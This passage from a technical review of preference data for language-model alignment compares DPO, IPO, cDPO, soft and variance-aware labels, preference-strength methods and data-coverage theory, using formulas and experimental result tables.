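$$\Big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big]\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\Big)^2\Big]$$

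where $p$ is again the share of people who prefer the better response and $\sigma$ is the reward model's predicted probability for it. The first factor favours pairs on which people agree strongly and to a similar degree. If $p = 0.9$ for every pair, it is 0.01. If half the pairs have $p = 0.8$ and half have $p = 1$, the average is the same but the factor doubles to 0.02.

The formula's second factor is the average squared score gap, which grows as pairs become clearer. For pairs with equal scores this factor is zero, because the loss is the same whichever response the labeller picks. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether wide gaps are better, and the case for them has to rest on the experiments.

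Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to measure the absolute score gap between the two responses in every training pair. They selected different shares of the data, starting with the pairs with the widest gaps, then trained a new reward model on each subset and ran PPO. They also tested this selection method with DPO, using implicit rewards to measure the gaps. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the best win rate for each kind of subset.

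| Model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset | Share kept in wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, PPO | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 60% |

Picking the best of several subsets gives both kinds of selection an advantage over the single run on all pairs. Comparing the wide-gap subsets with random ones is fairer, and the wide-gap subsets led by 6 to 11 points. When the researchers selected pairs starting from the narrowest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

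Cleaner labels probably account for much of the gain. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. In the fifth with the widest gaps, it matched the recorded label 83% of the time and gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half of the pairs. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40%.

For Llama-2-7B, keeping the pairs with the widest gaps raised the average gap from 1.28 to 1.89 but also lowered the variance from 1.13 to 0.93, so the experiment can't show that uniformity itself helps. Performance generally declined when the researchers kept less than about half of the data. They suggest that the remaining preferences were so consistent that the reward model learned too simple a rule, which is an argument for keeping some variety.

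### How far the results contradict each other

The two DPO selection methods differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Loss on held-out pairs | Signed implicit margin |
| Model that computes it | Copies of the model to be trained, tuned on half of the same dataset | A separate model, tuned beforehand |
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
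| Datasets | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7K | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow |
| Models trained with DPO | Four models, 7–9 billion parameters | Tülu 3 8B |
| Judge | ArmoRM in most analyses, then standard benchmarks | GPT-4o |

The two measures are closely related, because the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the signed margin, so a high loss means a low signed margin. If both selecting models ranked the pairs alike, the hardest tenth of pairs, which one method keeps, would all fall in the half that the other discards.

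Whether the selecting model was trained on the dataset it selects from may explain part of the conflict. If a model has trained on half of a dataset and still gets a pair from the other half wrong, the pair doesn't fit the pattern of the rest and could well be a mistake. A model tuned on other data may get a pair wrong because the dataset contains something new to it. Results on HH-RLHF offer some support. Narrow-gap pairs produced reward models worse than guessing when the model that measured the gaps had been trained on HH-RLHF. Qi and colleagues used a model tuned on other data to select a tenth of HH-RLHF, and that tenth gave 70.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full dataset. The two results come from different test sets, however, so they aren't directly comparable.

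Some of the results are compatible. Gao and colleagues found that training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback works well but that keeping far fewer pairs hurts performance. That could explain why Selective DPO did no better than random selection when Qi and colleagues limited it to a tenth of the data. The results conflict on the hardest tenth, which should do harm according to Gao and colleagues but matched or beat the full data in Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments. Resolving this would require training the same starting model on both selections, with both selecting models and equal numbers of pairs.

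### The same pair for different models

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model, because a pair that helps one model can harm another. They estimated each pair's influence by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on a validation set. A high estimate means that a training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

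The researchers computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, and continued training on the bottom, middle or top third. With the bottom third, the average margin on test pairs fell below zero. With the top third, the average margin kept growing but the test loss eventually rose, because a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank. Only training on the middle third improved results steadily. Their explanation is that validation labels are imperfect too, so the pairs that agree with them most strongly aren't necessarily the best.

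Computing influence takes hours even for small models, so the paper proposes a shortcut that keeps pairs in the middle range of two scores that are faster to compute. One is the policy's own implicit margin, and the other is the difference between the policy's loss on the pair and the loss of a copy tuned on the validation set. The table shows each model's win rate against its pre-DPO version on AlpacaEval prompts.

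| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| 64% chosen by an external reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% chosen for the model itself | 87.1 | 71.5 |

The same GPT-4 filter helped Llama but had no effect on Qwen, which supports the idea that a pair's value depends on the model. The shortcut also selected more of the same pairs for models in the same family than for models from different families.

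Other results suggest that difficulty varies less between models than this implies. In the Selective DPO study, four models learned the pairs in a similar order, and *Less is More* found a strong correlation between the implicit margins of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. When Qi and colleagues replaced the model they used for selection with ones from the Gemma 2 and Tülu 3 series, the resulting reward models' accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. Models may rank pairs similarly but, as the Qwen-2.5 results indicate, differ in how difficult a pair can be before training on it stops helping.

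In a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs ordered by a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved, but slightly less than with its own ordering, so a smaller model's ranking seems to work nearly as well.

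## Should a label record how strong the preference is?

Labels that record the strength of a preference usually make a reward model's predicted probabilities more accurate, and in a few experiments they also led to better responses. They have a mixed effect on how many pairs the model ranks correctly. Most preference data have only hard labels, which are the same whether 99% or 55% of people would agree with them. DPO is especially vulnerable to this loss of detail.

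### A margin without an upper limit

Suppose everyone prefers the warm reply to an insult. The DPO loss on this pair, $-\log\sigma(m)$, falls as the margin $m$ grows, from 0.049 at a margin of 3 to 0.0025 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10. It never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margin up. In the limit, the policy gives the insult a probability of zero. This happens at any value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

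It does no harm if the model stops producing the insult, but with only one label per pair, a 55/45 split looks the same as unanimous agreement. Opposite labels on similar pairs can limit how far the margin grows, unless the network is large enough to memorise each pair separately.

Reward models train on the same kind of loss as DPO, but RLHF applies its KL penalty in a separate step. As long as the reward model's score gaps stay finite, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO lacks.

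### IPO's fixed target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which dates from 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. With $h = \ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss on a pair is

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

DPO's margin is $\beta h$, and on that scale IPO's target is exactly 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +2 for the warm reply and −3 for the blunt one give $h = 5$, which meets the target. A larger gap between them raises the loss.

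If a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favour one response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $p - \tfrac12$ for IPO and $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for DPO.

| Share preferring the response | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains the difference between DPO and IPO through a general objective, in which the policy maximises some function of the preference probability minus a KL penalty. Using the log-odds as that function gives DPO, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds, and using the probability gives IPO. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability, so IPO's objective barely increases when a near-certain preference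 becomes more certain.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says IPO is robust to noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. The squared loss doesn't provide that bound by itself, since its gradient grows with the distance from the target, whereas the DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds 1. A better explanation is that IPO's target is finite, so a wrong label doesn't push the policy indefinitely in the wrong direction.

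IPO still doesn't account for the strength of each preference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a uniform target requires too large a margin when two responses are close and too small a margin when one is clearly better. The rule $p - \tfrac12$ helps only where opposite labels on the same or similar pairs average out.

IPO also controls only the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, it doesn't keep the probability of either response close to its value under the reference model. If the target gap is 5, log-ratios of −1 and −6 meet it just as +2 and −3 do, so likelihood displacement remains possible.

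Limiting the margin, as IPO does, doesn't correct a shared bias in the labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO and IPO with a method that trains the policy to match a reward model's score gaps. The methods performed similarly on unbiased data, but matching the score gaps worked significantly better on biased data.

### Assuming an error rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO) keeps the logistic loss and softens the label. It assumes that every label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong and gives the opposite label that much weight:

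$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - (1-\epsilon)$, which is zero at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

The best margin is therefore about 2.2 for an assumed error rate of 10% and 1.4 for 20%. If the margin has reached 3 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the derivative is positive, so the next step lowers the margin.

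Real random flips in the data produce the same limit, because the updates from correct and flipped labels cancel at this margin. If the labels already contain flips, cDPO adds to their effect. With 20% wrong labels and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average label on a pair with a clear winner is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and the best margin falls from 1.4 to 0.75. cDPO prevents extreme confidence but doesn't undo the label errors. The unbiased loss rDPO aims to undo them. cDPO also gives the warm reply the same target whether the other reply is an insult or a near-identical copy.

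### Using the annotators' own shares

If several annotators label each pair, developers can replace $1-\epsilon$ with the measured share $\hat p$ who prefer the response. The best margin then differs between pairs, as in the DPO column of the table above, and is zero when annotators split evenly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that these soft labels can preserve valid disagreement, and that developers can also ask annotators for probabilities directly.

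The loss on a soft label, which is the average of the annotators' votes, equals the average loss on their individual hard labels. Training on the soft label therefore gives the same signal as entering each vote as a separate example. The split between annotators is lost only when a developer reduces the votes to a majority label.

With a small panel, the best margin can again be unlimited, because the soft label is 1 if all four annotators, say, choose the same response. On a pair where the population splits 70/30, four annotators will all agree about 25% of the time. Adding one imaginary vote to each side changes the soft label from four out of four to five out of six, which limits the best margin to 1.6.

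### A reward model that predicts variance

An ordinary reward model can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. A gap near zero may mean that everyone finds the replies equally good, or that half of the annotators strongly prefer each one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, tried to separate these cases with a model that predicts a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every response. The chance of preferring the first response is then

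$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 76%, but so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Comparisons alone can't fix the scale.

The researchers fixed it by adding two "anchor" labels per response, which mark whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response's quality has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. If the chance of exceeding 0 is 69% instead, the standard deviation is about 2. The labels came from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The actual thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

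Fang and colleagues turned the votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM into soft preference labels. A tie counted as half a vote for each side, so three votes for one response plus a tie became a label of 0.875. They discarded evenly split pairs, which removed the strongest disagreements. The ten "voters" in PersonalLLM are reward models, so only the other three datasets show how people disagree.

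The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Llama-3 reward models of different sizes. The first two columns are for ordinary Bradley–Terry models, and the last two are for models that predict variance from soft labels.

| Size and data | Majority labels | Soft labels | Variance, no anchors | Variance, Skywork anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 58.6 | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 73.5 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
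| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 64.8 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 68.6 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 |
| 3B, MultiPref | 75.9 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 82.1 |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 69.0 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 |

Soft labels beat majority labels in five of these eight comparisons. They did better on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, in six. On MultiPref, for example, soft labels lowered the 8B model's Brier score from 0.244 to 0.203. But RewardBench has one correct answer per pair, so these comparisons don't test whether the predictions match the share of people who prefer a response.

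Predicting variance without anchors helped about as often as it hurt. With Skywork anchors, accuracy was higher than with ordinary soft-label training in every comparison, by 0.4 to 22 points. But the anchors also bring in outside knowledge from Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and Fang and colleagues did not train an ordinary reward model with the same extra information. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model rather than from representing disagreement.

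The score gaps were smaller with soft labels than with majority labels, as the theory predicts, but not necessarily on the pairs people disputed. *Diverging Preferences* trained on every annotator's label separately, which amounts to using soft labels, and found that the gaps didn't reveal which pairs were disputed.

Fang and colleagues also used the 3B models trained on MultiPref to tune a 1B policy, with UltraRM-13B as the gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the three models without anchors performed similarly. During PPO, the gold reward soon fell for policies trained with majority labels or with variance but no anchors, while the anchored models gave stable, strong results. The majority-label model had ranked more RewardBench pairs correctly than the soft-label model, so its accuracy didn't predict its performance in PPO. Majority labels also produce larger score gaps, which make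 a fixed KL penalty weaker relative to the reward. A fairer test would tune the penalty separately for each reward model.

The predicted variance also helped in choosing responses. Best-of-n sampling worked better when it ranked responses by a low quantile of their predicted quality than when it used a higher quantile. At the 10th percentile, a response with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.36 and ranks above one with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores −0.08.

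### Calibrating probabilities after training

A developer with only one label per pair can still estimate preference strength by pooling similar pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, did this for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork's preference data using histogram binning. They used an existing reward model's predicted probabilities to sort half of each dataset into 30 bins of equal size. They then replaced every prediction in a bin with the share of its pairs in which the first response was preferred. If the model predicts about 95% throughout a bin but the labels favour the first response in only 78% of its pairs, the calibrated probability is 78%.

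On the other half of the data, the calibrated probabilities matched the observed shares more closely. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF were close to 50/50, while most in Skywork were clear. Each PKU-SafeRLHF bin has roughly 1,400 pairs, so the sampling error of a share is about one percentage point.

The pooling loses detail, because 30 bins allow at most 30 different probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that binning can make probabilities more accurate on average while erasing differences between the cases in a bin. A bin at 70% could contain only 70/30 pairs, or a mixture of 40% unanimous pairs and 60% evenly split ones. The pooling also leaves any systematic mistakes in the labels uncorrected. Liu and colleagues used the probabilities to study how to monitor annotators and did not train a policy or reward model on them, so their work doesn't show whether such labels improve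 RLHF or DPO.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Rating scales record strength directly, but one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) replaced the scale with a second comparison, in which the annotator sees two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. For instance, the preference for a warm reply over an insult should be stronger than that for a warm reply over a near-identical copy.

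Their version of DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

with $m_{\text{weak}}$ held constant during the update. Otherwise, the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Even so, the loss at first fluctuated and could explode, because the margins had no limit. The researchers clipped $m_{\text{weak}}$ to a fixed range and computed it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. This stabilised training, but the stronger pair's margin still has no finite target. The method makes strong preferences count for more, whereas cDPO and IPO restrain all of them.

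Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback in two experiments. In the first, they derived the strength comparisons from the dataset's AI ratings. In the second, they used only 5,000 preference pairs and asked GPT-4.1 to compare how strong the preferences were. The table shows win rates against ordinary DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM.

| Use of preference strength | Comparisons from ratings | Comparisons from GPT-4.1 |
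|---|---|---|
| None: same required margin of 1 for all pairs | 54.9 | 53.1 |
| Rating difference as required margin | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Rating difference as weight on the loss | 53.7 | 50.7 |
| Preference over preferences, random pairings | 62.4 | 62.2 |

A required margin based on the ratings worked better than a fixed one in both experiments, which suggests that preference strength carries useful information, although the average size of the margin may also have differed. Random pairings clearly outperformed the rating differences only in the second experiment. The random-pairing method also had more supervision than ordinary DPO because it used about 10,000 extra GPT-4.1 judgements.

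Another version matched every preference with the same number of weaker ones. It raised accuracy on test pairs from 71% to 80%, but its win rate was only 57.8%. When the researchers replaced the strength labels with random ones, accuracy rose slightly and the win rate fell. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from how they matched the preferences, not from the strength labels.

Strength judgements are noisy as well. When ties were excluded, GPT-4.1 agreed with the order implied by UltraFeedback's ratings 75.4% of the time. Both sets of judgements came from AI models, so the study doesn't show that people find these comparisons easier or make them more reliably. Human strength ratings are also noisy, as the moderate initial agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference showed.

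### Two groups behind one number

The share of votes a response gets can reflect guessing as well as real disagreement. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who judges carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise guesses. At $\eta = 0.8$, a response that 90% of people prefer gets 82% of the votes, which makes disagreement look more common than it is. To distinguish guesses from minority views, they propose showing some pairs to the same annotator twice. Someone who holds a minority view should give the same answer both times, while someone who guesses will often change it.

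Soft labels can also hide distinct groups of annotators, even when everyone votes carefully. Suppose half of the annotators prefer warm replies to blunt ones and half prefer long replies to short ones. The soft labels are the same whether the people who like warmth are also the ones who like length or the two preferences are unrelated. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same vote shares, so nobody can recover the true groups from a dataset that omits who cast each vote.

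Even a perfectly calibrated reward model doesn't make the policy serve both groups in proportion. If 60% of people prefer the warm reply, the correct score gap between the two replies is 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that starts with even odds between them will learn to choose the warm reply about 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, while IPO's is 73%. A soft label keeps the margin finite, but the policy may still almost never write the reply the minority prefers.

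Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models so that the share of models favouring a response matches the share of annotators who do. A developer then trains a separate policy with each reward model, and the system can show several answers or let users choose a policy. A fairly small number of models may suffice, since copying the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators would give an expected squared error of at most 0.01, although real annotators never reveal their full preferences. In their experiments, the groups of reward models matched annotators' shares better than the best possible single reward model could. The reward models can be trained on soft labels without annotators' identities, but the developer must train and run several policies.

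### More labels or more pairs?

Fang and colleagues compared two ways of using votes that had already been paid for, but a developer also has to decide whether to buy more than one vote per pair. A budget of 40,000 votes could cover 40,000 pairs with one vote each or 10,000 pairs with four. None of the experiments above compares these options.

A simple calculation favours more pairs when new ones are cheap. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often people prefer the more sympathetic of two replies. With $B$ labels in total and $k$ labels per pair, the variance of the estimate is

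$$\frac{k\tau^2 + v}{B}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true shares between pairs and $v$ is the average variance of a single vote within a pair. If the shares average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, four labels per pair give 32% more variance than one label per pair. Repeated votes reduce the noise on each pair, but fewer pairs mean less variety.

The answer changes if new pairs are expensive, for example because a specialist has to write the prompts. If adding a pair costs as much as one label, the best number of labels per pair in this example is about three. But the calculation covers only an average, and training a reward model also depends on which prompts and responses the extra pairs would add. Checking calibration directly requires several labels on the same pair, so a developer could buy one label for most training pairs and many for each pair in a small test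 set.

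## Which responses must the data cover?

DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every response that any policy could generate. RLHF's KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, so its data only have to cover responses that nearby policies could generate. Both are worst-case results, and neural networks often do better because training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. In experiments with DPO, the quality of the chosen responses mattered most, and adding some of the model's own responses helped mainly when the chosen ones were already good.

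### Global and local coverage

Suppose there are only three possible replies to the panicking speaker: the warm one, the blunt one and a long numbered plan. The reference model produces each of the first two half the time and never produces the plan. Song and colleagues assume that the responses in the data come from the reference model, so no preference pair contains the plan.

Global coverage requires a single constant, $C_{\text{glo}}$, that bounds the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every policy. It fails here because a policy that writes the plan even one time in a thousand has an infinite ratio. Local coverage requires a bound, $C_{\text{local}}$, only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model (a KL ball). Any policy that ever writes the plan has infinite divergence, so it lies outside the ball. The policies inside divide their probability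 between the warm and blunt replies, so the ratio never exceeds 2 and local coverage holds.

Real language models give every text some probability, so the zero is an idealisation. If the reference model wrote the plan one time in 10,000, the global constant would be 10,000, which is the ratio for a policy that always writes the plan. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 could write it about 2.3% of the time, a ratio of roughly 230. At a divergence of 1, the ratio could reach about 1,550. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a small ratio, so Song and colleagues have to assume separately that the local constant is reasonably small.

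### A counterexample for DPO

Go back to the case where the plan never appears, and suppose DPO has learned the rewards of the other two replies almost perfectly. Song and colleagues allow the implicit reward, adjusted for $Z(x)$, a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the responses in the data. They then construct a policy whose implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both replies. Its probability for each is

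$$\pi(y) = \pi^*(y)\, e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The best policy's two probabilities add up to one, so these add up to less, and the remainder goes to the plan. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in each reward gives the plan 9.5% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%.

The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the margin, where the two errors cancel. So a policy can have the lowest possible expected loss and still write the plan most of the time. Such a policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity, because its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Song and colleagues prove the same result for IPO.

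The proof shows that such a policy exists among the policies with the same loss, but not that gradient descent would find it. The KL penalty alone makes the value collapse, so the result would hold even if the plan were an excellent answer.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had already used three responses to argue that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also has solutions PPO cannot reach. For example, if the only pair has the warm reply as chosen and the blunt reply as rejected, the DPO loss is zero for a policy that writes the plan 90% of the time, the warm reply 10% of the time and the blunt reply 0% of the time. Song and colleagues object that this construction needs labels without any randomness and allows arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, neither of which their own counterexample needs.

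### Why RLHF needs only local coverage

In RLHF, developers can keep the reward model's scores between $-R$ and $R$ by clipping or normalising them. The best policy for these bounded scores multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so any response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. This policy lies within a KL ball of radius $2R/\beta$ around the reference model.

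Within that ball, local coverage limits how much more often the policy can write a response than the data source does. Reward errors that are small on the data therefore stay limited on the policy's own responses. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the data, the gap between the best policy and the RLHF policy is at most of order

$$C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

For DPO, the corresponding bound has $C_{\text{glo}}$ in place of $C_{\text{local}}$, so it is useful only if global coverage holds.

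The difference comes from where each method measures the KL divergence. If the policy starts to write the plan, the plan appears in RLHF's fresh samples and is penalised, but it never appears in DPO's fixed dataset.

The theorem requires coverage of the whole KL ball, and Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the best policy alone isn't enough. The proof doesn't use exploration, and in the example RLHF would never discover the plan, however good it was. Summaries don't always reflect this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes the advantage of online methods to exploration and states that they need data covering only the best policy.

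The comparison also depends on limiting the reward model's scores, because RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the plan could receive an unlimited score. Even with limited scores, the ball can be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it extends to a divergence of 20, whereas a policy that always writes a one-in-10,000 plan has a divergence of only 9.2. Local coverage is then easier to satisfy than global coverage only if some responses are rarer than about two in a billion, as most individual texts of any substantial length are.

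### Adding fresh samples to DPO

If the missing penalty on fresh samples is what lets DPO drift, adding one should help. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It then samples new responses from the current policy and penalises those to which the policy assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO does not need to train a reward model.

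They compared the two methods on Reddit TL;DR with three random seeds, using GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The model trained with HyPO stayed much closer to the reference model and wrote better summaries. It also drifted less when training continued for five passes over the data.

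In a second experiment, they tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with HyPO. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO also had an extra penalty on long responses in this experiment, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. Sampling also made HyPO slower, with one pass taking 18 hours compared with 3 for DPO.

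Song and colleagues found that HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarisation, so controlling the divergence seems to account for only part of PPO's advantage. They suggest that PPO may also benefit from its explicit reward model, which may generalise better to new responses.

### Does an uncovered response keep its probability?

Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response appears in no preference pair. This seems to contradict the counterexample, since it would mean that the plan's probability could not change.

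Their proof treats each response's log-ratio as a variable that gradient descent can adjust independently. An uncovered response's variable doesn't appear in the loss, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But this treatment ignores the requirement that the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

A policy that gives each response its own adjustable score, or logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax does meet this requirement. However, the theorem's conclusion then holds for the logit but not for the probability. Suppose the warm reply and the plan start at 5% each and the blunt reply at 90%. If training raises the warm reply's logit by 1 and lowers the blunt reply's by 1, the plan's probability almost doubles to 9.7%, although its logit hasn't changed. If all three start at one third, the same update lowers the plan's probability to 24.5%.

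Neural networks depart further from the theorem because responses share parameters. After a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on one pair, the log-probability of any response $y$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin. The plan becomes more probable if its gradient points in a similar direction to the chosen response's gradient minus the rejected one's, as it might if it shares phrases with the warm reply. Only if the product happened to be zero would the plan keep its probability.

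This can help or harm. In a simplified version of an example from Song and colleagues, the policy represents each reply by a single feature, the amount of practical advice, which is 0 for the blunt reply, 1 for the warm one and 2 for the plan. Each reply starts with a probability of one third, and the data compare only the blunt and warm replies. If the warm reply's true reward is 1 higher and $\beta = 1$, DPO learns a reward of 1 per unit of advice, and the probabilities become 9% for the blunt reply, 24% for the warm one and 67% for the plan. The chosen response has become less likely, a form of likelihood displacement, but the policy has improved if the plan is the best reply. If a panicking speaker would hate the plan, the same extrapolation has made the policy worse.

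Song and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations. In one, 100 responses were described by 16 shared features, and the preference pairs came from only 50 of the responses. DPO and an online RL method made the best response more likely, even though it was absent from the data. In another, 500 responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of the 250 that were absent from the data, whose rewards could be arbitrarily bad. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response in a small neural network.

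When responses share features, probability ratios exaggerate how much is missing from the data. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, instead compare how much the features vary under each policy. Their coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the target policy is at most $C$ times the variance under the sampling policy. In the one-feature example, with the blunt and warm replies equally common in the data, this constant is about 1.7, although the probability ratio for the plan is infinite. The low value is informative only if the features capture what people care about.

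### DPO as a reweighting of the reference model

For responses that do appear in the data, Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \Big(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. The formula holds without the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are drawn independently. That is only approximately true when a labeller picks the better of two texts.

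The table works through the formula with invented numbers, this time with the plan in the data.

| Reply | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Ratio | Reference model | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 30% | 39% | 94% |
| Blunt | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| Plan | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 10% | 10% | 3% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises each ratio to the tenth power, so a modest difference between the chosen and rejected texts nearly eliminates the blunt reply. For rare responses, this can amplify differences that are due to chance. A reply that makes up 0.2% of the chosen texts and 0.1% of the rejected ones has a ratio of 2, which becomes a factor of 1,024. In 1,000 pairs, the reply would appear in two chosen texts and one rejected text, a difference that often arises by chance. If a reply never appears in the data, its ratio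 is zero divided by zero, so the formula does not determine its probability.

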